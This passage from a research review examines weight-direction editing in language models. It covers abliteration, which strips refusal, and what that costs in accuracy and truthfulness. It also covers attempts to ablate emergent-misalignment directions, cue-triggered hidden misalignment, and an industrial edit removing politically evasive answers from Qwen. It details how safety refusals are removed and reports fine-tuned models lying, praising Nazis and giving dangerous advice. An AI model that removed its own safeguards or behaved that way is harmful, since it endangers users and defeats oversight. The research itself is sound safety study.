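| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 | Exploratory |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |

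The last three rows come from a sentence in which each model had to give the best case against its own decision.

Fafuła emphasises that stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two model families, when it should have risen in both if removing refusal simply made a model less inhibited. The reversal is unlikely to be chance, but Gemma's average fell by less than a hundredth of the scale, which is weak evidence against that explanation. The fall also wasn't reflected in Gemma's behaviour, since the abliterated version's five attempts at a prediction agreed about as often as the original's.

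A more serious gap is that Fafuła did not delete a random direction from the same models as a control, so the optimism might come from losing the refusal direction or from any edit of that size. Fafuła argues that damage would produce noise and failures to follow instructions, whereas the abliterated Qwen followed the required format as well as the original did. This makes severe damage unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the optimism would appear in other roles, in other languages, or with other publishers' edits.

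### Two results that came from the software

When Fafuła used the weights as their publishers had released them, the abliterated Gemma gave more low-confidence answers than the original. Fafuła had nearly reported a different finding from a pilot that compared quantized models, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to save memory. In the pilot, the abliterated model gave no low-confidence answers, but different programs had quantized the two versions. The pilot models' five attempts also disagreed in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 per cent for the unquantized models.

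The second fault was in a chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the exact text a model reads. The abliterated Gemma came with an out-of-date template that wrapped its instructions in stray brackets and replaced line breaks with code. Fafuła found this by checking the rendered prompts token by token, then discarded the whole run and collected the data again with the original model's template. Anyone who compares two downloaded models without this check may be measuring a difference in their templates rather than their weights.

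### How much ability the edit costs

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, made three edited versions of each of three models, using a different implementation for each version. None of the nine lost more than 1.6 points on MMLU or on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday scenes. Results varied more on GSM8K, an arithmetic test.

| Model | Original GSM8K score | Three edited versions, lowest first |
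|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1%, 43.6%, 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 47.6%, 48.3%, 48.4% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1%, 70.5%, 72.4% |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so Yi's 18.8-point loss is far too large to be chance, though most of the other changes could be. Young suggests that refusal and arithmetic may share circuits, but the other two edits left Yi's arithmetic intact. Either the loss came from that particular edit's implementation, or the other two edits removed less refusal. Young counted refusals for only one of the three implementations, so the data don't show which explanation is right.

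Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, a larger comparison by the developer of a toolkit for examining edited models, tested 23 published variants of a single small Google model. Four were not refusal edits, including one that was described as uncensored but refused exactly as often as the original.

The original model scored 87 per cent on GSM8K. Most variants scored slightly higher, though some of that is noise, since two variants with identical weights differed by half a point. Four lost more than 20 points. One of these, which had also been fine-tuned further, could still do much of the arithmetic but no longer wrote the answer in the required format. Its score rose from 60 to 81 per cent when the marking accepted any final number. The other three had lost real ability, yet they complied with fewer harmful requests than most of the refusal edits, so removing refusal thoroughly did not require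 heavy damage.

The developer reports several early mistakes like those Fafuła found. An unclosed marker for hidden reasoning lowered every multiple-choice score by about 25 points, and stale data from the original model made one measure of change 600 times too large.

### A loss of truthfulness that careful editing did not cure

TruthfulQA scores fall more consistently than arithmetic scores. *What does abliteration actually cost* (2026) tested a popular abliterated version of Qwen3.5 27B, which lost 0.7 points on MMLU but 6.9 on TruthfulQA. The model's publisher had described the method as crude. The method took the refusal direction from a fixed layer and included no check on what else removing it changed.

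The writer guessed that crude selection explained about three quarters of the loss, and tested this by editing the same model again with the full selection procedure from the 2024 experiment. The careful version lost 6.2 points and the crude one, measured again alongside it, lost 7.0, so better selection recovered only about an eighth of the loss. The careful version refused none of 39 harmful requests and the crude one refused seven, so the smaller loss did not come from removing less refusal.

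Some of the remaining loss may be avoidable. Three published edits of the same Qwen model lost 3.2, 7.0 and 8.2 points on TruthfulQA, according to a comparison on the model-hosting site FriendliAI. Wollschläger and colleagues also reduced the loss in other models by training the direction instead of averaging. Among the Gemma 4 E4B variants, one complied with 86 per cent of harmful requests, up from 31 per cent in the original, and lost only 0.3 points. Another complied with every request and lost 9.3 points.

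A later LessWrong post, *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, examines whether edited models forget the truth or state it less often. A simple classifier using Qwen's activations distinguished true statements from false ones with 87.3 per cent accuracy before a careful edit and 86.7 per cent after it. But the model's own accuracy at choosing between one true and one false answer fell from 49.9 to 46.3 per cent.

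The change was larger when the models wrote their own answers. The share of Qwen's answers containing at least one falsehood rose from 18.6 per cent before the edit to 30.6 per cent after it. For Llama 3.1 8B the share rose from 42.2 to 47.7 per cent, and for Gemma 2 9B it barely changed. Many of the new falsehoods were invented details. For example, the original Qwen answered that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, but the edited model confidently named one.

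This suggests that the edit changed what Qwen would assert but left its knowledge largely intact. The evidence comes from one edited copy of each model. It has probably had little outside scrutiny, because LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of a language model. The result is still worth repeating because the experiment used a control model and predictions fixed in advance.

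### Why removing refusal might change other things

One explanation is that the direction carries more than refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in subject and style as well as in harm, and a difference of averages picks up some of all this. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, found that the usual direction in a small Qwen model had a cosine of −0.22 with a direction for logic and 0.18 with one for coding. To clean it, Cristofano estimated how much of the refusal direction such protected concepts could account for, then subtracted that part:

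r̃ = r − Aw.

The columns of A are the directions to protect, and w holds how much of each to subtract. On Qwen3-VL 4B, the ordinary edit and the cleaned edit both reduced refusals to zero, but the cleaned edit changed the model's predictions on ordinary text about 47 times less.

Cristofano's full set of concept directions accounted for only about 3.5 per cent of the variation in the refusal direction of a related model, so it is surprising that subtracting them helped so much. Some of the improvement may come from gentler editing, because the cleaned edit also used its own rule for how strongly to change each layer. Cristofano measured only how well the models predicted text, and did not test for changes in disposition.

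Crude editing would explain the side effects on arithmetic well, because some edits of Yi and Gemma did severe damage and others did none. But it is a poor explanation for the loss of truthfulness, since a careful edit of Qwen3.5 reduced truthfulness nearly as much as a crude one.

The remaining possibility is that refusal is one expression of a more general caution. Removing it should then make other answers consistently bolder and less guarded, however precisely the editor locates the refusal direction. Fafuła's models became more optimistic and used fewer words of doubt, and Qwen invented details, both of which fit this explanation. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), abliteration reduced the share of summaries that toned down their source from 12.3 to 3.7 per cent, even though toning down a summary is not refusing. Four of the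 Gemma 4 E4B variants were not refusal edits, and one of these targeted hedging. It refused almost as often as the original but lost 3.7 points on the stricter TruthfulQA score, so this score can fall along with hedging even when the model still refuses.

Models also become more likely to report on themselves. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to Gemma 3 27B's residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. When there was one, the unedited model said yes 10.8 per cent of the time. Removing the refusal direction raised this to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The researchers think safety training taught the model to deny having thoughts, and that this denial depended partly on refusal.

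*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares ablating the refusal direction with ablating random directions, which Fafuła's experiment did not do. The paper studies prefills, which are words that someone else inserts at the start of a model's answer. Models are normally less likely to say that they intended an adversarial prefill than that they intended a control answer. In Gemma 3 27B, this gap averaged 17.6 points after the researchers ablated random directions, close to its normal size, but only 2.4 points after they ablated the refusal direction. In this experiment, at least, the side effect came from ablating the refusal direction in particular.

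General caution does not explain all the side effects. Gemma 2 did not state more falsehoods after the edit, and one Gemma 4 variant lost most of its refusals while remaining almost as truthful. The most likely explanation is that careless editing causes most of the severe losses of ability, while changes in candour and caution come from links between refusal and other behaviour, and these links vary from model to model.

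### Removing a direction labelled "deception" or "malice"

These explanations have different implications for removing a misaligned disposition such as deception. If side effects come from crude editing, a developer who chooses the direction carefully and limits the edit's strength can expect to remove deception and little else.

If the direction itself mixes several traits, the side effects depend on the examples used to find it. Deceptive answers may also involve role-play, persuasion or attention to what the listener believes, so deleting the direction that separates them from honest answers could make the model worse at writing fiction or at noticing that a user has misunderstood something. A direction for malice might include the ability to recognise hostile intent, and a model without it might be slower to spot a scam. The developer could reduce such effects by choosing better examples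 or by subtracting the directions to be protected from the one being removed, as Cristofano did.

Of the concept directions that Cristofano compared with the refusal direction in one model, the deception direction overlapped with it most. Deleting the deception direction from that model might therefore weaken refusal too.

If a disposition is part of a broader tendency, estimating its direction more accurately won't prevent side effects. The same willingness to withhold the truth might lead a model to keep a confidence, bluff in a game and mislead a user, so removing it would end all three. Removing malice might likewise remove bluntness, or the readiness to tell users they are wrong.

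There is already some evidence that internal features labelled "deception" affect more than deception. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), researchers suppressed features related to deception and role-play, and the model almost always claimed to be conscious. Its truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them strengthened. Both scores come from altered models, so they don't show that suppression makes the unaltered model more truthful. The claims of consciousness are more important here, because few developers would think to test for them after removing deception.

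*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Steering a model away from lying had little effect on tasks that did not involve deception. But the researchers checked this with general tasks, and a model's inclinations could change without affecting its performance on those.

### Why ordinary benchmarks would miss the change

Fafuła's experiment shows how a change of disposition can leave accuracy untouched. Suppose that a share rises in a fraction q of weeks, and a model with no skill predicts a rise in a fraction p of them. Its expected accuracy is

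pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When q is one half, this equals one half whatever p is, so a model that always predicts a rise would get the same score as one that predicts a rise half the time. In a rising market, the model that always predicts a rise would look more skilful. On the largest companies' shares, the abliterated Gemma's bets gained an average of 0.57 per cent in rising weeks and lost 0.61 per cent in falling ones, while the original model's bets averaged close to zero in both.

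A test's format can also hide changes. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that instructing Llama 3.1 8B to answer with a single letter is enough to suppress much of its refusal. The original model may therefore already behave rather like the abliterated one on a multiple-choice benchmark.

Editors often rely instead on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the edit has moved the model's probabilities for the next token:

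KL = Σ P log(P / Q),

where P is a token's probability before the edit and Q its probability after. They usually compute it for the first token of answers to harmless prompts. The careful edit of Qwen3.5 scored only 0.034, which would normally count as a clean result. The prompts behind that figure were not ones that tempt a model into falsehood, and the measure is also forgiving where a model is undecided. If the probability of a true answer falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and that of a false one rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the model's preferred answer has changed from true to false, but the divergence is only 0.02.

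To find side effects unrelated to refusal, a developer would have to compare the original and edited models on open-ended questions and on choices with no right answer. They would also have to test a control model, edited by the same amount along a random direction.

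## Attempts to edit out emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment has come closest to deleting an unwanted disposition the way abliteration deletes refusal. Emergent misalignment is the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow narrowly harmful fine-tuning. It suits such experiments because researchers can produce it in open-weight models with few resources and compare the result with the well-behaved original.

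### How narrow training produces broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Most of this misbehaviour disappeared when the requests asked for nearly the same flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so the model had apparently learned something from the intent behind the code.

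The usual test has a second language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions and the model. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions but 6 per cent on a set of 48. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives figures for two other models, about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 4.7 per cent for an open-weight Qwen coding model. One study's rate is therefore a poor guide to another's, and the comparisons that matter are between versions of the same model.

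Most attempts to remove emergent misalignment have used three datasets that Turner and colleagues released in 2025, which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

### Blocking a persona during training

Nadaf looked for the source of the misbehaviour in Qwen2.5-14B before giving the model any harmful training. Nadaf had the model answer a question, then ran the model on that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. The answer was the same both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the writer. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept the four directions in each field that accounted for most of the difference. The sets from different fields overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

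Nadaf calls the common structure a persona subspace. A subspace is all the combinations of a few directions. Projecting it out removes the component along each direction, as Coalson and Hong did with their lists of refusal directions.

Nadaf applied this projection at three middle layers while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice, then switched it off for the test. None of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent. The protection lasted through a second pass over the training data, after which the rate was 0.02 per cent.

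But the projected model had not learned the narrow behaviour either. The ordinary fine-tuned model, which had been trained on reckless financial advice, gave such advice 90 per cent of the time when asked about finance, and the projected model never did. Nadaf had allowed in advance for a drop of only 5 percentage points. The two results are not independent, because the same alignment rating measures both, and anything that raises alignment everywhere will lower the score for reckless advice. The projection might have removed a misaligned persona or the model's ability to represent bad characters at all. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish between these possibilities.

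The projection did much less once the model was misaligned. Applied at run time after the harmful fine-tuning, it removed 36 per cent of the misalignment (95 per cent interval 17 to 52), while a random projection removed none. Yet when Nadaf added the leading direction of the same structure to the original model, the rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 45.4 per cent, and nearly all the answers were still coherent.

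The result after training may have been weak because the projection covered only three of the model's 48 layers, so the others could write the structure back. Or fine-tuning may have built routes to misalignment outside the subspace. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

Drake and Eberstadt also obtained a partial effect in other Qwen2.5 models, where ablating a model's own misalignment direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent. But when they steered a model away from the direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, the rate rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent in three separate training runs. Steering by the same amount in random directions did not raise the rate. Steering away subtracts a fixed amount, so it can push activations past zero, where a projection would stop, and training may then have compensated by pushing them back.

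A gentler method penalises the model during training when particular internal features move in the direction associated with misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports a version that cut misalignment by 95 per cent and improved performance on the narrow task. But according to Nadaf, the misalignment re-emerged when that training continued for a second pass over the data. All these methods also require control of the fine-tuning that causes the misalignment, so a developer who discovers it afterwards needs to edit the trained model instead.

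### Three edits after the fact

Nadaf tried three such edits, all to the weights. The tests did not involve generating and judging answers. They measured how much more probable the model made a fixed misaligned answer than a fixed aligned one:

M = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer),

averaged over many prompts. When this margin rises by 1, the ratio between the two probabilities grows by a factor of about 2.7. The margin can register changes too small to alter what a model writes, which makes it sensitive, but it is not a rate of misbehaviour.

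The first edit tested whether a disposition to be misaligned can be separated from the ability to write as a bad character, such as a villain in a story. Nadaf found directions for both in the original model, removed from the disposition direction whatever it shared with the character-writing direction, and projected the remainder out of six weight matrices. If the disposition were separable, the margin for misaligned answers should have fallen further than the margin for writing in character. Instead, the margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 and the margin for writing in character by 0.46. The difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and this was the least sensitive of the three tests, so the result gives no sign of a separable disposition but doesn't rule one out.

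Nadaf made the second edit to three models that were already misaligned, one for each of the advice datasets. Each consisted of the original weights W plus a low-rank adapter BA. Nadaf deleted the part of BA that wrote into the persona subspace. Fine-tuning had raised the margin by about 30 in each model, and the deletion lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15. The deleted part made up 0.3 per cent of the adapter's change to the weights.

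The subspace can strongly influence behaviour while holding little of the update, because an update can increase the signal along a direction without writing along it. The original weights can do the writing instead. Suppose an original layer writes 2 units along d for every unit it reads along another direction, s. If an adapter in an earlier layer adds 3 units along s and none along d, the stream ends up with 6 more units along d. Deleting the adapter's component along d would change nothing, since it has none. An earlier result fits this explanation. When Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along the subspace, 26.6 per cent of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction.

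The refusal edit, by contrast, uses weight orthogonalization, which changes each whole matrix, including what was there before fine-tuning. It would have stopped the original layer in this example from writing along d.

### A test for removal or suppression

The third edit did change whole matrices. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the attention and MLP output matrices in three layers of the original model, then tested whether this had removed the capacity for misalignment or only suppressed it. Misalignment should be harder to bring back if the edit removed that capacity, whereas if the edit only suppressed it, an intervention that induces misalignment in the unedited model should work just as well on the edited one.

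Nadaf pushed the edited and unedited models by adding the leading persona direction to the residual stream in increasing doses. A dose of 0.15 means a vector 15 per cent as long as a typical activation. Nadaf defined the onset as the lowest dose that raised a model's margin by more than 4 above its starting point. Both models reached the onset at 0.15, and the edited model's margin then rose 1.21 times as steeply as the unedited one's (95 per cent interval 1.12 to 1.37). True removal should have delayed the onset and made the margin rise less steeply. A random direction never brought the edited model to the onset. The doses were 0.075 apart, so the test would have missed a small delay, but the steeper response also counts against removal.

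Nadaf extracted the persona structure again from the edited model to check whether the disposition had moved to a new direction, which would have made pushing along the old one the wrong test. About 97 per cent of the structure lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

That figure probably reflects the edit's limited coverage rather than regrowth, since nobody had trained the model after the edit. The edit covered six matrices in three layers, and the rest of the model could still write into the same subspace, as Nadaf acknowledges. If the edit had covered every matrix that writes to the residual stream, as in the 2024 experiment, nothing could have remained along those directions. The result shows only that a partial edit leaves the structure in place.

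The matching onset is also less damaging than it looks. The edit didn't change the matrices that read from the residual stream, so the model could be expected to respond to an injected signal much as before. Refusal also returned when Arditi and colleagues restored the deleted signal. By this standard, abliteration suppresses refusal rather than removing it, even though it makes the models comply.

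Whether suppression is good enough depends on what could supply the missing signal in practice. Ordinary users don't inject vectors into a model, but further training might restore the signal, as it restored refusal in some of Glass and colleagues' edited models. An untested prompt might also restore it. The injection test is useful because it shows that the model can still respond to the signal, but it doesn't measure how likely the behaviour is to return.

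The third edit also started from a model that was not misaligned, and tested whether editing makes such a model harder to push into misalignment. A developer with a misaligned model would want to know whether editing can remove the misalignment. Only the second edit addressed that question, and it did not change the original weights.

### The weights that nobody edited

Nadaf attributes the three failures to the target the edits shared. All the edits took directions found in activations and projected them out of weight matrices, but in the weights those directions overlap with the misalignment direction about as little as random ones would. The measurement behind the overlap claim came from an earlier version of the experiment, and Nadaf can no longer reproduce it from the surviving records.

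A more promising target is a set of eight directions shared by the updates that made the three advice models misaligned. In a new fine-tuning run, 17.1 per cent of the update to the writing matrices fell within those eight directions, compared with the 0.16 per cent expected by chance. Blocking updates along them during the run lowered the margin for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random set. But misaligned answers fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent, and blocking the eight directions also cut the margin for writing in character from 9.3 to 3.5. Nadaf did not test projecting these directions out of a model after training. Until someone does, the claim that post-hoc editing fails applies to only one way of choosing what to edit.

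All these results come from a single model, in which the original insecure-code effect was weak. Nadaf's insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while the control models, trained on the same code but given an educational purpose, did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. Betley and colleagues found the reverse.

Researchers have also questioned emergent misalignment itself. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately and make them immune to further bad training. The immunity disappeared when the researchers evened out superficial properties of the data, and the models could then be misaligned and repaired repeatedly. Nadaf replies that the researchers had generated the uneven answers for their own repair data, so the flaw does not carry over to earlier experiments.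 Even so, a repair that further training can undo has hardly removed the misalignment.

### Misalignment that waits for a trigger

Nadaf also gave the third edited model a prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected, without injecting anything. The margin for misaligned answers rose. Nadaf writes in the main text that the margin passed the onset threshold, but twice writes in the appendix that it did not. This was a single measurement on one model, so it is at most a hint that a prompt can bring back what an edit has suppressed.

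Much stronger evidence about triggers comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who studied models repaired by training instead of editing. Mixing harmless examples into the harmful data, or fine-tuning on harmless examples afterwards, made the models look well behaved on the standard questions. The researchers then asked the same questions with a cue that resembled the harmful data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

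| Model and training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

In the last row, the cue was a note saying the question was for a class. This result changes how to interpret Betley and colleagues' control experiment, at least for GPT-4.1. Giving the flawed code an innocent purpose had left some of the misalignment hidden until a prompt mentioned that purpose. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, showed almost no such hidden misalignment.

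Later training on harmless data worked far better than mixing. It left a little misalignment, mostly in two of the eight questions, which a developer might reasonably accept for such a large improvement. It is still unclear how such training works. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites an experiment in which 35 steps of training on either secure code or correct health advice realigned a GPT-4o model that had been misaligned by training on insecure code. The researchers who ran the experiment suspected that the health advice mainly suppressed the misalignment, since health advice has little to do with code.

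Prompts with no obvious relation to harm can trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds a training instruction that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt telling it that it was malicious and evil. The trained model could be misaligned under quite different prompts, including one that told it to be a direct, honest assistant. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

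None of these repairs deleted a direction, so the results do not show whether a direction edit would leave the same triggers behind. They do show that the standard questions can miss misalignment that remains after a repair. A developer testing an edited model would therefore need to know what caused the misalignment and use prompts that resemble it.

### Whether misaligned models share a direction

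If every misaligned model used the same direction, a developer could find it once and delete it wherever needed. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that something like this was true, a claim that Li, Dai and colleagues dispute in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). By the latter's account, Soligo and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for models trained on different datasets, using the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers, and found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

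Li and colleagues point out that the datasets used to support the claim all consist of people asking for advice. They added datasets in other formats and compared the directions again.

| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
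| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The last row is the most telling, since the content of the two datasets is the same and only the format differs.

They then ablated directions in an Olmo-3.1-32B that had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code version of Olmo more than tripled them, to 15.28 per cent. A developer who used a direction from someone else's experiment could therefore make a real model more misaligned.

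It is not obvious why deleting one direction made things worse, since two directions with a cosine near zero should be largely unrelated. The reason may be that zero is not a neutral value, an objection that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* raised about refusal. Suppose the medical model's answers typically measure −8 along the insecure-code direction, where higher values go with misaligned answers. Setting the component to zero would then move a typical answer 8 units toward misalignment. This is only a guess, and the published comparison did not include ablating a random direction, which would show how much of the increase comes from ablation in general.

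Li and colleagues go further and argue that emergent misalignment isn't the adoption of a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. In another comparison, models that had only been told to act evil showed no such pattern on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives the idea some independent support. They could predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well a model would later behave on different questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning.

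*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports low similarity between directions from different datasets, in a related kind of misalignment, and concludes that there is no single "evilness" vector. Nadaf's persona structure, however, came from the model before any harmful training, and injecting it was enough to cause misalignment. Both positions can hold if a general persona contributes part of the effect and the training data determine the rest. Drake and Eberstadt likewise describe the persona as partly shared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark covering 13 datasets, finds that models that misbehave at similar overall rates can do so in different ways, but that one component accounts for 77.5 per cent of the pooled variation between behaviours.

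### Shared attention heads

Even if models share a direction, different parts of each model might produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of the three advice datasets. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in each layer, by how far each one moved the original model towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one head doing so would be less than one in a thousand.

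While each model answered questions, the researchers replaced the output of its top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

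Coherence did not fall. The researchers also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another. On average, this reproduced between 59 and 119 per cent of those heads' usual effect on the preference for misaligned answers, so the heads seem to function similarly in all three models.

These figures come from nine questions, each asked 16 times, and from the three datasets whose directions were already known to be similar. The study therefore adds detail to the claim of a shared mechanism but doesn't resolve the objection about insecure code. The replacement also requires running both models together, so it isn't a weight edit that someone could release. Copying back a head's original weights might not have the same effect, because the head's output also reflects changes in earlier layers.

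### How this compares with refusal

Ablation removes emergent misalignment less completely than it removes refusal. In Lee and colleagues' replication, removing the refusal direction cut refusal rates from above 90 per cent to a few per cent. Comparable run-time interventions reduced misalignment by 36 per cent in Nadaf's model, about half in Drake and Eberstadt's and 71 per cent in Li and colleagues'. Some of the gap may be due to method, since Nadaf applied the projection at only three layers.

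The examples are also harder to collect. An ordinary chat model refuses nearly every harmful request, so a few hundred prompts give a clean average. A misaligned model may misbehave in one answer out of twenty, and its misaligned answers can also differ from the rest in topic and style. All the researchers except Nadaf computed their directions from misaligned answers, so a developer using their methods would have to catch the model misbehaving before looking for the cause.

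Adding a single direction caused refusal, and deleting the same direction stopped it. That symmetry is less dependable for emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes steering misaligned models along single internal features. Some features worked very well, and strengthening one linked to safety warnings cut a Qwen model's misaligned answers from 20.7 to 2.5 per cent. But the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to reverse it across the different kinds of training data. So even if adding a vector induces a bad disposition, deleting that vector may not remove it.

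Refusal directions are also more interchangeable than misalignment directions. In Joad and colleagues' tests, a direction for one safety category could be used to stop refusals in another. When Li and colleagues swapped directions between their medical and insecure-code models, the misalignment got worse.

None of these studies took a model that was already misaligned, projected its own misalignment direction out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and then let it answer freely. The same kind of edit worked for refusal in thirteen chat models in 2024. The partial results from run-time ablation suggest that this edit would reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it, but they come from narrower interventions. No one has fine-tuned a model edited this way further to see whether the misalignment returns.

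## Direction edits aimed at other unwanted behaviour

Developers have also used direction edits against faults unrelated to emergent misalignment. The largest case comes from the information company Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe turning two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B, into their own models for legal, tax and news work. Before retraining the Qwen models, they edited out what they call a misaligned behaviour. The larger one has 397 billion parameters, more than five times as many as any model in the 2024 refusal experiment.

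### Who called the behaviour misaligned

According to the model card for the smaller edited model, hosted by FriendliAI, Qwen would refuse to answer, deny documented facts or give a stock evasive reply on some politically sensitive subjects, although it candidly discussed comparable subjects elsewhere. To find the direction, the researchers wrote prompts about 866 topics in Chinese politics, society and international relations.

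They judged the behaviour by the Public AI Constitution, a written set of values based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which requires a model to be impartial as well as safe and helpful. The constitution is listed in the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications*, and several of its authors also worked on Thomson, so some of the people who removed the fault had helped to define it.

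Alibaba may not consider this behaviour a fault, and may have trained it in to comply with Chinese rules on political content. In that case, "misaligned" means out of line with the new owner's values, and the edit resembles abliteration, in which one party removes what another deliberately trained in. But denying documented facts goes beyond refusing, and is closer to the deceptive behaviour a safety researcher would want to remove.

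### Separating the direction from the correction

Chen and colleagues found the direction v in the usual way. They recorded activations just before the model began to answer, then subtracted the average for neutral prompts from the average for sensitive ones. They drew both sets of prompts from the same list of topics, so v should not simply represent the topic. It might still represent how sensitive a question is, rather than any particular way of avoiding it, which could explain how one direction might control refusals, denials and evasions together.

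The new part of the method is the correction. Ordinary orthogonalization adds −v(vᵀW) to a matrix W, which is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. The row, vᵀW, determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input, and the column, −v, determines what it adds to the residual stream. Chen and colleagues kept the row and replaced the column with another vector, b:

W′ = W + b(vᵀW), where vᵀb = −λ.

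Multiplying by vᵀ gives vᵀW′ = (1 − λ)vᵀW, so λ is the fraction of the signal along v that the edit removes. Setting b = −λv gives the ordinary edit, but many other choices of b remove the same fraction. The researchers wanted the b that would least disturb the model's other behaviour.

To estimate the disturbance, they measured how sensitive the model's predictions were to each entry in a layer's output. The measure is the Fisher information, Fᵢ, which is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the next token as entry i changes. They added a small floor to every value, giving hᵢ = Fᵢ + 0.05F̄, where F̄ is the average, and then set

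bᵢ = −(λ/s)(vᵢ/hᵢ), with s = Σ vᵢ²/hᵢ.

Entries with a large hᵢ get a smaller share of the correction.

If v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (3, 8) and λ = 1, then s = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2 and b = −(1, 0.5). If the unedited layer outputs (5, 0), that output has a component of 3 along v. The ordinary edit subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), while the new edit subtracts (3, 1.5) and leaves (2, −1.5). Both results have zero component along v, but the new edit changes the sensitive second entry by 1.5 instead of 2.4.

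The new edit may have a drawback. If the layer had written exactly v, the ordinary edit would have left nothing, but the new edit leaves (−0.4, 0.3). This trace of the signal lies at right angles to v, where later training might learn to use it. That is algebraically possible, but the algebra is no reason to think it happened in Qwen.

An edit with λ below 1 is also reversible, whereas a full projection destroys the information needed to undo it. If λ is 0.8, a fifth of every entry in the row vᵀW remains, so someone who knew v, b and λ could work out the original weights.

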